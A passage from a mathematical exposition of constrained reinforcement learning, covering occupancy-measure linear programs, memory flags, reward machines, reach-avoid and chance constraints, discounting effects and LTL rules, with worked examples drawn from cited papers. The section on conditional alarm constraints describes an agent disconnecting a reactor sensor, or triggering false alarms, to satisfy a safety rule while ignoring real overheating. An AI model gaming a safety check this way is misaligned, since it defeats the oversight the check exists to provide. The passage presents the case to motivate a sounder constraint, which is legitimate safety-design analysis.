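The values of $F$ are fixed weights, so a bound on $\mathbb{E}[F]$ is a linear constraint. If $F$ is 1 for runs that break a rule and 0 for the others, the expectation is the probability of breaking it. Any chance constraint on a complete run is therefore linear too, however complicated the rule. (If the rule also depends on the state reached after the final action, one extra step with a dummy action takes care of it.)

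*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) uses this construction for objectives that depend on the share of time a run spends in each state, though the construction is not limited to such objectives. The paper's motivation resembles the venting problem, because optimising a function of the average visits can give a different policy from optimising the average of that function over individual runs. In one experiment, an agent has six steps in a three-state environment and should divide each run evenly among the states. The policy that uses the history does so in every run, whereas the policy optimised on average visits randomises in all three states and divides some runs unevenly.

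If the state holds the full history, two policies with the same occupancy measure produce the same distribution over runs, so every requirement about that distribution passes the same-measure test. Such a requirement can still fail the mixture test, for example if an owner will accept double vents either in none of the runs or in at least half of them.

### How much memory a rule needs

Storing the full history can make the linear program very large. With two actions, there are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ possible action sequences over 20 steps, even if the environment is deterministic. A linear program over all the histories would have about 2.1 million variables. Solvers can handle some programs of that size, but at 40 steps there are about 1.1 trillion sequences. If the environment also has two possible responses to each action, the count reaches 1.1 trillion after only 20 steps.

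Most of this information is irrelevant to any particular rule. Two histories of the same length that end in the same state belong to the same class if, for every possible continuation, the verdict is the same after either history. The memory needs only one value per class, because nothing else about the past can affect the verdict. "Never vent twice" has three classes (no vents, one vent, two or more) however long the run is. With a single underlying state, two actions and 20 steps, the program has 120 variables.

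Schmid, Miller and colleagues make this kind of reduction in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026). They consider it generally intractable to store the history in dynamic programming, which finds the best actions by working backwards from the last step. But a single binary variable can record whether the run has stayed safe. Since they want to minimise the cost of safe runs only, they also store the cost so far, much as a budget counter would.

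Some rules need more memory. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, test a rule that an agent must not be outside a safety zone for more than three of the past 20 steps (15%). The next step completes the window, so the memory has to cover only the previous 19 steps. Unless the agent has already broken the rule, it was outside in at most three of them. That leaves 1,160 of the 524,288 possible patterns, plus one value for "already broken", so 1,161 values are enough.

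Other rules allow little compression. If the second ten steps must repeat the actions of the first ten exactly, the memory must distinguish all 1,024 possible sequences at the halfway point. Combining unrelated rules also enlarges the memory, because their numbers of memory values multiply. Ten yes-or-no flags give 1,024 combinations, and the program needs a copy of every original state for each combination that can occur.

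### Reward machines as compact memory

A reward machine is a standard way to write down this kind of memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of machine states, rules for which events move the machine between them, and a reward function for each state. In the paper's example, a robot must fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to "has coffee" when the robot reaches the coffee. The robot earns a reward only if it delivers the coffee, and the run ends when it does so or breaks a decoration.

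The reward depends on the past because the robot earns 1 for entering the office with coffee and 0 for entering without it. It depends only on the present if each state pairs the robot's position with the reward machine's state. These pairs are the states of an ordinary MDP, which has its own flow equations and polytope. To write a constraint, the designer has the machine output costs instead of rewards and bounds their expected sum. A constraint written this way can separate policies that have the same occupancy measure over the original states.

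A reward machine can tell two histories apart only if a finite set of regular expressions can. Toro Icarte and colleagues give unlimited counting as an example of what it can't do. This matters less when there is a deadline, since counting vents over 20 steps takes 21 machine states. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that reward machines cannot express specifications over infinite sequences, which need other automata.

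The machine also needs a reliable way to detect events. Usually, a labelling function turns each environment state or transition into a list of events. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes the labelling function by letting the machine test the environment state directly with logical formulas. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds vision-grounded machines from natural-language task descriptions, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) deals with noise.

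Detection errors matter for safety because the constraint applies to the recorded events. Suppose a sensor misses 5% of vents. A policy that always vents at step 1, and vents again only if the flag is still down, satisfies the constraint because it never vents with the flag up. But it vents twice in 5% of runs.

### The policy must be able to read the memory

A linear program over the enlarged state returns a policy whose actions may depend on the memory's value, so the agent must have access to that value when it acts. It is not enough for the designer to use the memory during planning or for a monitor to log it.

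Suppose venting is useful only when the pressure is high, which happens independently with probability 0.5 at each step, and each useful vent is worth 1. Under "never vent twice", the best policy that reads the flag vents the first time the pressure is high and has an expected value of 0.75.

Suppose an engineer deploys this policy without the flag and averages its behaviour over the two flag values. When the pressure is high at step 2, the flag is up half the time, so the new policy vents with probability 0.5. Its value is still 0.75 and its measure over the original states is unchanged, but it vents twice in 12.5% of runs. A policy that can't read the flag can satisfy the rule only if it never vents at one of the two steps, which reduces the value to 0.5.

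The planner could instead require from the start that the policy ignore the flag. The probability of venting at step 2 under high pressure must then be the same for both flag values, that is,

$$x(0,\text{vent})\,x(1,\text{hold})=x(1,\text{vent})\,x(0,\text{hold}).$$

Like any rule that equates action probabilities in two states, this one is not linear. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*, use equations of this form whenever several states look the same to the agent. With two actions, each state beyond the first in such a group adds one quadratic equation. Müller and Montúfar solved these problems with a general nonlinear solver, in mazes with up to 199 states where the agent saw only the eight neighbouring cells. The problem can therefore be manageable, but such a solver may stop at a solution that is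 only locally optimal.

How much an agent loses by not reading the memory varies from task to task. Low and Kumar trained a recurrent neural network, which updates a summary of the past at each step, to predict whether a trajectory is safe. They then compared policies with and without this summary, aiming for 90% of trajectories to comply. The policies without it did worse on three tasks (Walker, Hopper and Car-Circle) but performed decently on almost all the tasks. Low and Kumar suggest that the current state can carry indirect information about the history. That is plausible for a limit on average speed over the last 50 steps, since an agent's current speed is a good clue to its recent average, but the venting controller's current state gives no such clue to its history.

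### When the state is already the full text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. If the state is that text and the action is the next token, the state already contains the full history, so no flag is needed. For texts of bounded length, a limit on the expected value of any function of the finished text is linear in the occupancy measure. Examples are "at most 1% of answers contain a working password" and "the average harm score is at most 0.2".

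With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens, too many for anyone to list the measure or write down the flow equations and solve them. A developer can still estimate the left side of a constraint by averaging over sampled texts. With 10,000 samples, an estimated rate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. But if a failure occurs once in a million texts, 10,000 samples would most likely contain no failures.

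Linearity still lets the developer train on reward minus a penalty, where the penalty for each text depends only on that text. But a single network with a fixed number of parameters can't produce every distribution over texts, so the measures it can achieve may not form a polytope or even a convex set. The guarantees of the linear program therefore don't automatically carry over to training.

The text the model receives may also omit some of what happened. A conversation can outgrow the length the model can process, software can replace its early part with a summary, and an agent that edits files or sends messages changes things outside the text. A rule such as "never send the same payment twice" then depends on whether the text still includes the earlier payment, just as the venting rule depends on the flag.

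## Can "never go there" and "get there with high probability" be written linearly?

A rule that an agent must never enter certain states needs no memory, because a single visit already breaks it. If $B$ is the set of forbidden states, the rule is

$$\sum_{s\in B}\sum_a x(s,a)\le 0.$$

"Never go there" can be written as a linear constraint that the occupancy measure's entries for forbidden states sum to zero. Entries can't be negative, so each of these must be zero. Because every step has a positive discount weight, the constraint holds exactly when the agent has zero probability of visiting a forbidden state at any step. It fails only for long-run frequencies, which a single visit doesn't change.

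For the machine that can run fast or carefully, "never degrade" means $0.18f=0$, so the operator must always run it carefully, which gives a value of 10. The best policy had to randomise under the earlier cap of 0.5 degraded visits, but it doesn't have to here. The number of forbidden visits can't be negative, so the plane where it equals zero touches the polytope without cutting through it. The feasible set is therefore a face of the polytope, and its corners are corners of the original polytope, which correspond to deterministic policies.

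Sometimes no policy can obey the rule. If careful running also degraded the machine with probability 0.001, the constraint would force both $f$ and $c$ to zero, but the flow equations require at least one visit to the normal state. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) describes the set of starting states from which some policy stays safe with certainty. From any other state, every policy has a positive probability of eventually leaving the safe region, so the designer must accept some risk or change the system.

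A planner can check without a linear program whether any policy is certain to avoid the forbidden states. It deletes the forbidden states, then every action that might lead to a deleted state, then every state left without actions, and repeats until nothing changes. If this deletes a starting state, no policy is certain to stay safe from there. Deletion also avoids a numerical problem with solvers, which treat very small numbers as zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, a solver would treat a visit that is certain to happen at step 1,375 as no visit.

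### Expected visits and the probability of entering

Suppose the owner allows the agent to enter $B$ with probability at most $\delta$. Replacing the 0 in the constraint with $\delta$ bounds the expected number of visits to $B$, not the probability of entering it.

One agent enters an unsafe zone in every run and leaves after one step. Another enters in 1% of runs but stays for 100 steps. Without discounting, both average one step in the zone per run, although the first is 100 times as likely to enter it.

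Without discounting, the expected number of visits is the sum of the per-step probabilities of being in $B$, which, as in the venting example, bounds the probability of entering from above. If $N$ is the number of visits in a run,

$$\Pr(N\ge1)\le\mathbb{E}[N].$$

When entry is possible, $\mathbb{E}[N]=\Pr(N\ge1)\cdot\mathbb{E}[N\mid N\ge1]$, so the bound is too high by a factor equal to the average number of visits in the runs that enter. If every entry lasts 100 steps, a cap of 0.01 on expected visits allows entry in only 0.01% of runs.

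Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call replacing a cap on probability with a cap on visits a conservative approximation. Every policy that meets the cap on visits also meets the cap on probability, but some policies that meet the cap on probability exceed the cap on visits.

Expected visits are the better quantity to limit when harm accumulates, as a worker's radiation dose does with every minute in the zone. They are less suitable for collisions, since a collision is usually no worse if the model stays in its "collided" state for 100 steps.

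To limit the probability itself, the designer has to make each run count at most once. If $B$ is absorbing and the agent starts outside it, the constraint is

$$\sum_{s\notin B}\sum_a P(B\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\le\delta,$$

where $P(B\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state lies in $B$, and $x$ counts visits without discounting. The left side is the expected number of entries. Since no run can enter twice, it is also the probability of entering. The transition probabilities are fixed weights, so the constraint is linear. With a deadline, the designer can instead check only the last state, because, as Schmid and colleagues note, a run with an absorbing unsafe state has been safe throughout exactly when it ends in a safe state.

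If the agent can leave $B$ and carry on, a flag like the one for venting can record the visit instead. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) shows that an optimal policy can be a mixture of two deterministic policies that depend on the flag, when there is a deadline and one such constraint.

Giving each state a separate copy for every time step isn't enough to get the probability of ever entering an unsafe zone by adding up entries of the measure. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) uses a model of this kind, in which a run can visit each state at most once, so every entry is a probability. But an unsafe zone that exists throughout the run has a copy for every step, and adding up the entries for those copies gives the expected number of visits again.

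### What discounting does to a late entry

With a discount factor of 0.99, entering an absorbing unsafe state at step 500 adds only $0.99^{500}\approx0.0066$ to the discounted count of entries. An agent that is certain to enter the state at that step therefore satisfies a limit of 0.01 on discounted entries, even though the limit looks like a 1% cap on risk.

The discounted number can be interpreted as a probability. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats discounting as a random end to the run, like the machine's chance of being scrapped after every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, only 0.66% of runs last until step 500. The constraint limits the probability of entering before this random end. That is the right quantity for a device that goes out of service at such a rate, but it gives little information about a device meant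 to operate safely for 500 steps.

When runs have a known last step $T$, a designer can correct for the discount. No visit has a weight below $\gamma^T$, so

$$\Pr(\text{enter})\le\mathbb{E}[\text{visits}]\le\gamma^{-T}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{discounted visits}].$$

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this chain to work out how far a discounted constraint can miss its target. They divide the allowed risk $\delta$ equally among the steps and discount each share as they discount the visits. For $\delta=0.01$, $T=500$ and a factor of 0.99, the total allowance is about 0.00198 discounted visits. An agent with a 30% chance of a single visit at the last step stays within it. To guarantee that the chance of any visit is at most 1%, the designer would have to reduce the allowance to $0.01\times0.99^{500}\approx0.000066$, which allows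 almost no chance of an early visit. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless found that discounting worked better in their experiments, where they trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone.

A planner with a deadline can discount the reward without discounting the risk. In the per-time-step measure, the weights on reward can shrink with each step while the weights on first entries stay at 1, and both weighted sums are linear in that measure.

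### Reaching a place

"Reach the charging station with probability at least 0.9" requires a lower bound instead of an upper bound, which reverses the effects of the two errors. Counting every visit made the avoidance constraint too cautious, but it makes the reaching constraint dangerously weak. An agent with a 1% chance of arriving and staying for 90 steps makes 0.9 expected visits, so it satisfies the constraint. Discounting now errs on the side of caution, because a late arrival counts for less than it should.

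| What the designer counts | Cap on entering a bad place | Floor on reaching a good place |
|---|---|---|
| Every visit, undiscounted | Safe, but may be far too strict | Can accept agents that rarely arrive |
| First entry, discounted | Can accept agents that enter late | Safe, but may be far too strict |
| First entry, undiscounted | Exact | Exact |

Discounting can also distort the objective. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent at position 0 must reach position 5. The five steps cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while pushing against the wall at position 0 costs 1 each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk costs about 11.4 and pushing forever costs 10, so the optimal agent never leaves. Without discounting, the walk costs 15 and pushing forever has infinite cost.

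Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give an exact linear program for several targets at once. Let $F_1,\dots,F_k$ be the target sets, which may overlap, and let $F$ contain all their states. Every state in $F$ is absorbing, and the agent starts outside $F$. For each non-target state and action, the variable $x(s,a)\ge0$ is the expected number of times the agent takes that action there, without discounting. For each target state $g$, the variable $z(g)\ge0$ is the probability of ending up there. The constraints are

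$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mu(s)+\sum_{s'\notin F}\sum_{a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for each } s\notin F,$$

$$z(g)=\sum_{s'\notin F}\sum_{a'}P(g\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for each } g\in F,$$

$$\sum_{g\in F_i}z(g)\ge r_i\quad\text{for each target set } i.$$

The first line contains the usual flow equations. The second gives the expected number of arrivals at each target, which equals the probability of arriving because an agent never leaves a target. The third sets the required probabilities.

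These equations can't represent a policy under which the agent might get stuck. Suppose an action leads to a pit with probability 0.4 and to a target otherwise, and the agent can never leave the pit. The expected number of visits to the pit is infinite, and its flow equation is $x=0.4+x$, which has no solution. The program would exclude the action even though it has a 60% chance of success. To prevent this, Etessami and colleagues first delete every state that cannot reach a target. The probability of falling into the pit then drops out of the equations.

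An agent can also choose to loop forever where it could still reach a target. Suppose it stands beside a door and can wait or go through. The flow equation is $x(\text{wait})+x(\text{go})=1+x(\text{wait})$, so $x(\text{go})=1$, and no finite solution represents waiting forever. This is harmless when the requirements are minimum probabilities of reaching targets. Etessami and colleagues show that one can revise any such policy to always keep some chance of reaching a target without lowering any of the required probabilities. But if the room behind the door is dangerous and the designer wants to cap the probability of entering it, waiting forever may be the only safe policy. Adding a "stop" action that ends the run lets the linear program represent that policy.

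With these precautions, the program has a solution exactly when some policy meets all the floors. Dividing each entry of the solution by its state's total gives a stationary policy that meets them. Memory doesn't help if the targets are absorbing.

### Trading one target against another

Etessami and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a single choice among three actions. The first reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2. The second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. If $x_1,x_2,x_3$ are the probabilities of choosing the three actions, they add up to 1, and

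$$z_1=0.6x_1+0.5x_3,\qquad z_2=0.8x_2+0.5x_3.$$

The pairs $(z_1,z_2)$ that the agent can achieve form a triangle with corners $(0.6,0)$, $(0,0.8)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. If the agent must reach target 2 with probability at least 0.6, the best policy takes the third action two thirds of the time and the second action otherwise, which reaches target 1 with probability 1/3. If the agent must also reach target 1 with probability at least 0.4, no policy works, because it can then reach target 2 with probability at most 0.56. Choosing evenly between the first two actions gives $(0.3,0.4)$, which is worse for both targets than always taking the third.

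In larger problems, a planner can check in time polynomial in the size of the MDP whether any policy meets a given list of floors. Drawing the whole trade-off curve exactly is harder. Etessami and colleagues construct models with only two targets in which the number of corners on the curve grows faster than any polynomial in the number of states. They also show that a planner can efficiently approximate the curve to any chosen accuracy.

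### Reaching one place while avoiding another

*Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) combines a goal with a required minimum level of safety. In its example, an agent chooses once between two actions. Action $a$ is always safe and reaches the target with probability 0.5. Action $b$ leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.4. An agent that maximises the probability of reaching the target safely always chooses $b$, although $a$ is much safer.

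Suppose the designer instead maximises the probability of reaching the target and requires the agent to stay safe with probability at least 0.9. Only $b$ is risky, so the constraint is

$$0.4\,x(b)\le0.1,$$

and the agent chooses $b$ with probability 1/4. If $b$ reaches the target whenever it avoids the unsafe state, and never otherwise, the overall probability of success is $0.75\times0.5+0.25\times0.6=0.525$. Without the safety floor it would be 0.6, and with $a$ alone 0.5. The agent uses up the whole 10% allowance to gain 2.5 percentage points.

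With a floor of 99%, the probability of $b$ falls to 1/40. At 100% it is zero, and the constraint becomes a "never enter" rule. Wagner and colleagues prove a matching result for a much wider class of safety requirements. If the requirement must hold with probability 1, some stationary policy is optimal. For lower floors, the best policy may have to pick one of two stationary policies at random at the start and follow it throughout.

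Separate floors on the probability of staying safe and the probability of reaching the target don't determine how often both happen in the same run. If an agent stays safe with probability 0.9 and reaches its target with probability 0.525, it may do both in as few as 42.5% of runs. In the example, every successful run is also safe, so the figure is 52.5%. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) sets a floor on doing both by adding a flag with three values. The flag is 1 while the agent is safe and still on its way, and it changes permanently to 2 if the agent reaches the target or to 0 if it enters an unsafe state first. The probability of success is the probability that the flag ends at 2, which is linear in the occupancy measure at the last step. This constraint still allows policies that sometimes give up on the target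 to reduce cost.

If the state is continuous, such as a robot's position, the linear program has infinitely many unknowns. *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2017) approximates it with a finite one. The program of Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues also allows such approximations, but it is exact only when there are finitely many states and actions.

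### If the alarm sounds, stop

Many safety rules apply only under a condition. "If the alarm sounds, stop with probability at least 0.99" limits a ratio:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{alarm and stop})}{\Pr(\text{alarm})}\ge0.99.$$

Multiplying by the denominator gives

$$\Pr(\text{alarm and stop})-0.99\,\Pr(\text{alarm})\ge0.$$

Flags can record whether the alarm has sounded and whether the agent has stopped in response. The probabilities of both events are then linear in the occupancy measure, and so is the constraint.

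*Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rearrangement to find the highest conditional probability any policy can achieve. The method picks a threshold, tests whether any policy exceeds it, and narrows the range. Maximising the numerator and minimising the denominator separately wouldn't work, because different policies might be best for each. An older method sends every run that can no longer meet the condition back to the start, which creates many loops in the model. Avoiding those loops made the calculation up to several orders of magnitude faster.

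Any policy under which the alarm never sounds satisfies the rearranged constraint, even though the original ratio is undefined for that policy. Češka and colleagues consider only policies under which the condition has a positive probability. A linear program can't impose that restriction, because "greater than zero" is a strict inequality.

This matters when the agent can influence the alarm. Suppose a reactor overheats in 5% of runs, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each run it finishes and 0 for each run it stops. With a working alarm, it must stop in at least 99% of the overheating runs, so its average reward is at most $0.95+0.05\times0.01=0.9505$. If it can disconnect the sensor beforehand, the alarm never sounds, and the agent can finish every run, including those that overheat, for an average reward of 1 while still satisfying the constraint.

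Requiring the alarm to sound with some minimum probability would rule this out, but it would also penalise an agent that makes alarms rarer by preventing overheating. The agent could also meet the minimum with false alarms, which would even help it satisfy the original rule. If it ignores real alarms in 0.1% of runs, it can comply by triggering and obeying enough false alarms that an alarm sounds in 10% of runs.

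A better addition is a cap on the harmful event itself:

$$\Pr(\text{overheat and not stop})\le0.0005.$$

This constraint is also linear once the state records overheating. Its bound of 0.0005 is 1% of the original 5%. Disconnecting the sensor no longer helps, because running through every overheating gives a probability of 0.05, which exceeds the bound. False alarms don't change the left side of the constraint, and preventing overheating lowers it.

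## Which requirements about order and repetition over time are linear?

Some requirements concern the order or repetition of events. For example, a hospital robot should visit the disinfection room before it enters a ward, a server should answer every request, and a drone should keep returning to its base. Designers often write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL). "Linear" here means that each run is evaluated as a single sequence of events, and is unrelated to linear constraints.

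An LTL formula combines labels that are true or false in each state, such as "at base", using "and", "or", "not" ($\neg$) and two operators that refer to time. $X\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step. $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ ("until") means that $\psi$ holds at some step and $\varphi$ holds at every step before it. $F\varphi$ ("eventually") is short for $\text{true}\,U\,\varphi$, and $G\varphi$ ("always") is short for $\neg F\neg\varphi$.

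| Rule | Formula | What one must remember | When the verdict on a run is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before B | $\neg B\,U\,A$ | Whether A or B came first, if either has occurred | As soon as A or B occurs |
| Every request is eventually answered | $G(\text{request}\to F\,\text{answer})$ | Whether a request is pending | Never |
| Return to base again and again | $G\,F\,\text{base}$ | Nothing beyond the current state | Never |

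The formula for "A before B" also requires A to happen at some point. An owner who would accept a run with neither event has to add "or $G\neg B$".

No finite part of a run determines whether the run satisfies the other two rules. A request that has been pending for a million steps may still get an answer, and a drone that has returned a thousand times may never return again. So a flag that changes once and then stays fixed, like the one for venting, can't record whether a run satisfies either rule. Counting visits doesn't work either, because the expected number of returns is infinite even if the drone keeps returning forever in only 1% of runs and never returns in the others.

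### From a rule to a linear constraint

Suppose a warehouse robot stands in a corridor, where it can wait or take a customer's request. Once it has taken a request, it can wait or try to fetch the item from the basement. It succeeds with probability 0.9, answering the request and returning to the corridor. Otherwise it falls down the stairs and stays broken. The robot earns an undiscounted reward of 1 for each request it takes. The owner wants the probability that the robot answers every request it takes to be at least 0.7.

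The planner first turns the rule into an automaton, which changes state as events occur, like a reward machine without the rewards. This one has two states, "clear" and "pending". A request moves it to "pending" and an answer moves it back. A run satisfies the rule exactly when the automaton is in "clear" infinitely often. An automaton with this kind of acceptance condition is a Büchi automaton.

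Next the planner adds the automaton's state to the MDP's state, so the corridor becomes two states, "corridor, clear" and "corridor, pending". The enlarged MDP is called the product.

For some rules, the automaton's next state depends on what the agent will do later. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) uses the rule "end up in one of two safe cells, stay there forever, and never enter the unsafe cell". Its automaton starts in one state and later jumps to one of two others, depending on which cell the agent will stay in. The past doesn't determine which cell that will be, so the jump becomes an extra action by which the agent in effect announces its choice. Automata that need at most one such jump are called limit-deterministic, and every LTL formula can be translated into one.

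The third step is to find the end components of the product. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, that the agent never leaves while it uses those actions and within which it can get from any state to any other. With probability 1, every run eventually stays in one. The robot has three:

- waiting in the corridor with nothing pending;
- waiting in the corridor with a request pending;
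- lying broken with a request pending.

Every fetch might break the robot, so serving customers forever isn't an end component. An end component is accepting if it contains an accepting state of the automaton, which in this example is "clear". In an accepting end component, an agent that chooses at random among the component's actions visits every state in it infinitely often with probability 1, so it satisfies the rule. The robot's only accepting end component is waiting with nothing pending.

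Finally, the planner adds an action called "settle", which means "stay in this end component from now on" and stops the count of visits. Let $t$ and $f$ be the expected numbers of requests taken and fetches made, and let $z$ be the probability of settling in each component. The linear program maximises $t$ subject to

$$t+z_{\text{clear}}=1+0.9f,\qquad f+z_{\text{pending}}=t,\qquad z_{\text{broken}}=0.1f,\qquad z_{\text{clear}}\ge0.7.$$

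The first three equations are flow equations. Waiting before settling would add the same amount to both sides, so it cancels. The last line is the owner's rule, which is linear. Each fetch uses 0.1 of the 0.3 allowance, so the robot can take three requests on average. It visits the corridor with nothing pending 3.7 times in expectation, and on each visit it takes a request with probability $3/3.7\approx81\%$ and otherwise settles.

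Etessami and colleagues handle several rules at once in the same way. In their example, a server has two clients, each of whom wants every request answered. They add one absorbing end state for each set of rules that the agent can satisfy together from some point on. The probability of satisfying a rule is then the sum of the probabilities of reaching the end states whose sets include it, and a minimum on each rule's probability is one linear constraint. Ten rules can require up to 1,024 end states, one for each subset of the rules.

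### How large the program gets

The linear program grows with the product of the MDP and the automaton, and solving it takes time polynomial in their sizes. But translating a formula into a limit-deterministic automaton can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length, according to *LTL-Constrained Steady-State Policy Synthesis* (Křetínský, 2021). Growth like $2^{2^n}$ reaches 65,536 at $n=4$ and about 4.3 billion at $n=5$. The decision problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so no method can avoid such growth in the worst case.

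Křetínský thinks this is rarely a problem in practice, because the formulas people write tend to have very small automata. That fits the examples here, which need two or three states. A designer can also skip the translation by drawing a limit-deterministic automaton directly, which makes the whole calculation polynomial.

### Why the agent may have to remember its own decision

The robot's 81% policy works only if the robot remembers that it has settled. Without that memory, it would take another request with probability 81% every time it was in the corridor. It would never stop serving customers, so it would eventually break with a request pending, and the probability of satisfying the rule would fall from 0.7 to 0. The automaton doesn't provide this memory, because it is in "clear" both before and after the robot settles.

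Wagner and colleagues give a starker example. An agent starts in a state marked with a star. Action $a$ keeps it there, and action $b$ takes it away for good. The objective is to see the star infinitely often, and the constraint is to see it only finitely often with probability at least 0.9. A stationary policy that chooses $b$ with any positive probability eventually leaves, so it achieves the objective with probability 0. A stationary policy that never chooses $b$ violates the constraint. But an agent that randomizes once at the start, staying forever with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaving at once, meets the constraint and achieves the objective with probability 0.1.

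This is consistent with the result that every policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, because policies with the same measure can still behave differently. With a discount factor of 0.9, the coin-flipping agent has 1 discounted use of $a$ and 0.9 of $b$. The stationary policy that chooses $b$ with probability $0.9/1.9\approx47\%$ has the same measure, yet it always leaves. So the objective fails the same-measure test for the discounted measure. These rules depend only on what happens in the limit, which the discounted measure does not determine.

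When the objective and the single constraint are both rules of this kind, a mixture of two stationary policies on the product is enough. Wagner and colleagues prove this by counting variables. Their program has one balance equation for each maximal end component (one that no larger end component contains), plus the constraint. With $n$ such components, some optimal solution has at most $n+1$ positive variables, so the agent needs to choose between two options in at most one component. Each of the two policies takes one of those options.

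In their example, one action leads with probability 0.75 to a region where the agent can satisfy both the constraint and the objective, and otherwise to a trap where it satisfies neither. The other action leads to a region where the agent can satisfy the constraint, but not together with the objective. If the constraint must hold with probability 0.9, the agent takes the first action with probability 0.4. It then satisfies the constraint with probability $0.4\times0.75+0.6=0.9$ and the objective with probability 0.3.

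The warehouse robot also has a solution of this form, even though its objective is a total reward. It can refuse all requests with probability 0.7 and otherwise serve customers until it breaks, which takes ten requests on average. This policy and the 81% policy both average three requests and satisfy the rule with probability 0.7. As with the fleet of machines, the linear program can't distinguish the two, although the first would leave about 70% of a fleet of robots idle.

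### Rules that a run can finish

Some rules are easier because a finite part of a run is enough to show that the agent has satisfied them. These rules are called co-safe, and they include "Visit A, then B" and "A before B" as written above. Once the agent has satisfied one, nothing it does later can undo that, so it can focus entirely on another rule.

Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, use this to simplify the linear program when the objective and the constraint are both co-safe rules. The program counts visits only until the agent satisfies one of the two rules. After that, the agent maximizes its probability of satisfying the other. The planner computes this maximum probability for each state beforehand and uses it as a fixed weight in the program, so the probabilities of satisfying both rules remain linear.

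In their example, an agent starts in place 1 or place 2 with equal probability. Its goal is to reach P as often as possible, subject to reaching Q with probability at least 0.9. From place 1, it can go to P and stay there, or search for Q. A search finds Q with probability 0.1, and the agent returns to place 1 either way. From place 2, it can go to either P or Q and stay there.

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of going directly to P from each place, $q_2$ the probability of going to Q from place 2, and $n$ the expected number of searches. An agent that finds Q from place 1 can still reach P with certainty, so that event has a weight of 1 in both sums:

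$$p_1+0.1n=0.5,\qquad p_2+q_2=0.5,$$

$$\Pr(\text{P})=p_1+0.1n+p_2,\qquad \Pr(\text{Q})=0.1n+q_2\ge0.9.$$

The best solution has $p_1=0$, $n=5$, $p_2=0.1$ and $q_2=0.4$. The agent reaches P with probability 0.6 and Q with probability 0.9. From place 1 it searches until it finds Q and only then goes to P, so it has to know whether it has already found Q. Even a time-dependent policy isn't enough, because the search may take any number of steps.

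In an earlier version of the work, *How hard is it to solve constrained sc-LTL planning problems?* (2025), Xuan and Wang tested the method on a grid of 20 cells. The objective was to visit A and then B, and the constraint was to visit C with at least a given probability. The two automata have three and two states, so their product with the grid has at most 120 states. No policy could reach C with probability above 0.64, because the route runs past cells that trap the agent. The constraint had no effect when the required probability was below about 0.21. Until the agent had satisfied one of the rules, its policy randomised in only one cell. Each linear program took about 0.002 seconds to solve.

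This shortcut doesn't work for every LTL requirement. An agent can never finish a task like "return to base again and again", so for such tasks the planner has to go back to using end components.

### At most 5% of the time in maintenance

An owner may care how often something happens in the long run, not just whether it keeps happening. "At most 5% of the time in maintenance" is a linear constraint on the long-run frequencies, since it requires the maintenance entries to sum to at most 0.05.

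For the machine that can run fast or carefully, time in repair counts as maintenance. Let $f$, $c$ and $d$ be the long-run fractions of time spent running fast, running carefully and in repair. Then $d=0.2f$ and $f+c+d=1$, so capping $d$ at 5% allows $f=0.25$ and $c=0.70$. The average reward is 1.20 per step, compared with 1 for always running carefully and 1.67 for always running fast. The recovered policy chooses fast on about 26% of visits to the normal state, and with probability 1 the long-run fraction of time in repair is 5%.

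Individual runs can differ much more if the agent can settle into separate regimes. Suppose an operator installs one of two pumps and can't exchange it later. The first never needs maintenance, and the second is in maintenance 10% of the time. Choosing between them with equal probability gives an average of 5%, which satisfies the constraint, but half the runs are at 0% and the other half are at 10%.

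The owner can instead impose the limit within each regime. For every maximal end component $C$,

$$\sum_{\text{maintenance in }C}x(s,a)\;\le\;0.05\sum_{\text{all of }C}x(s,a).$$

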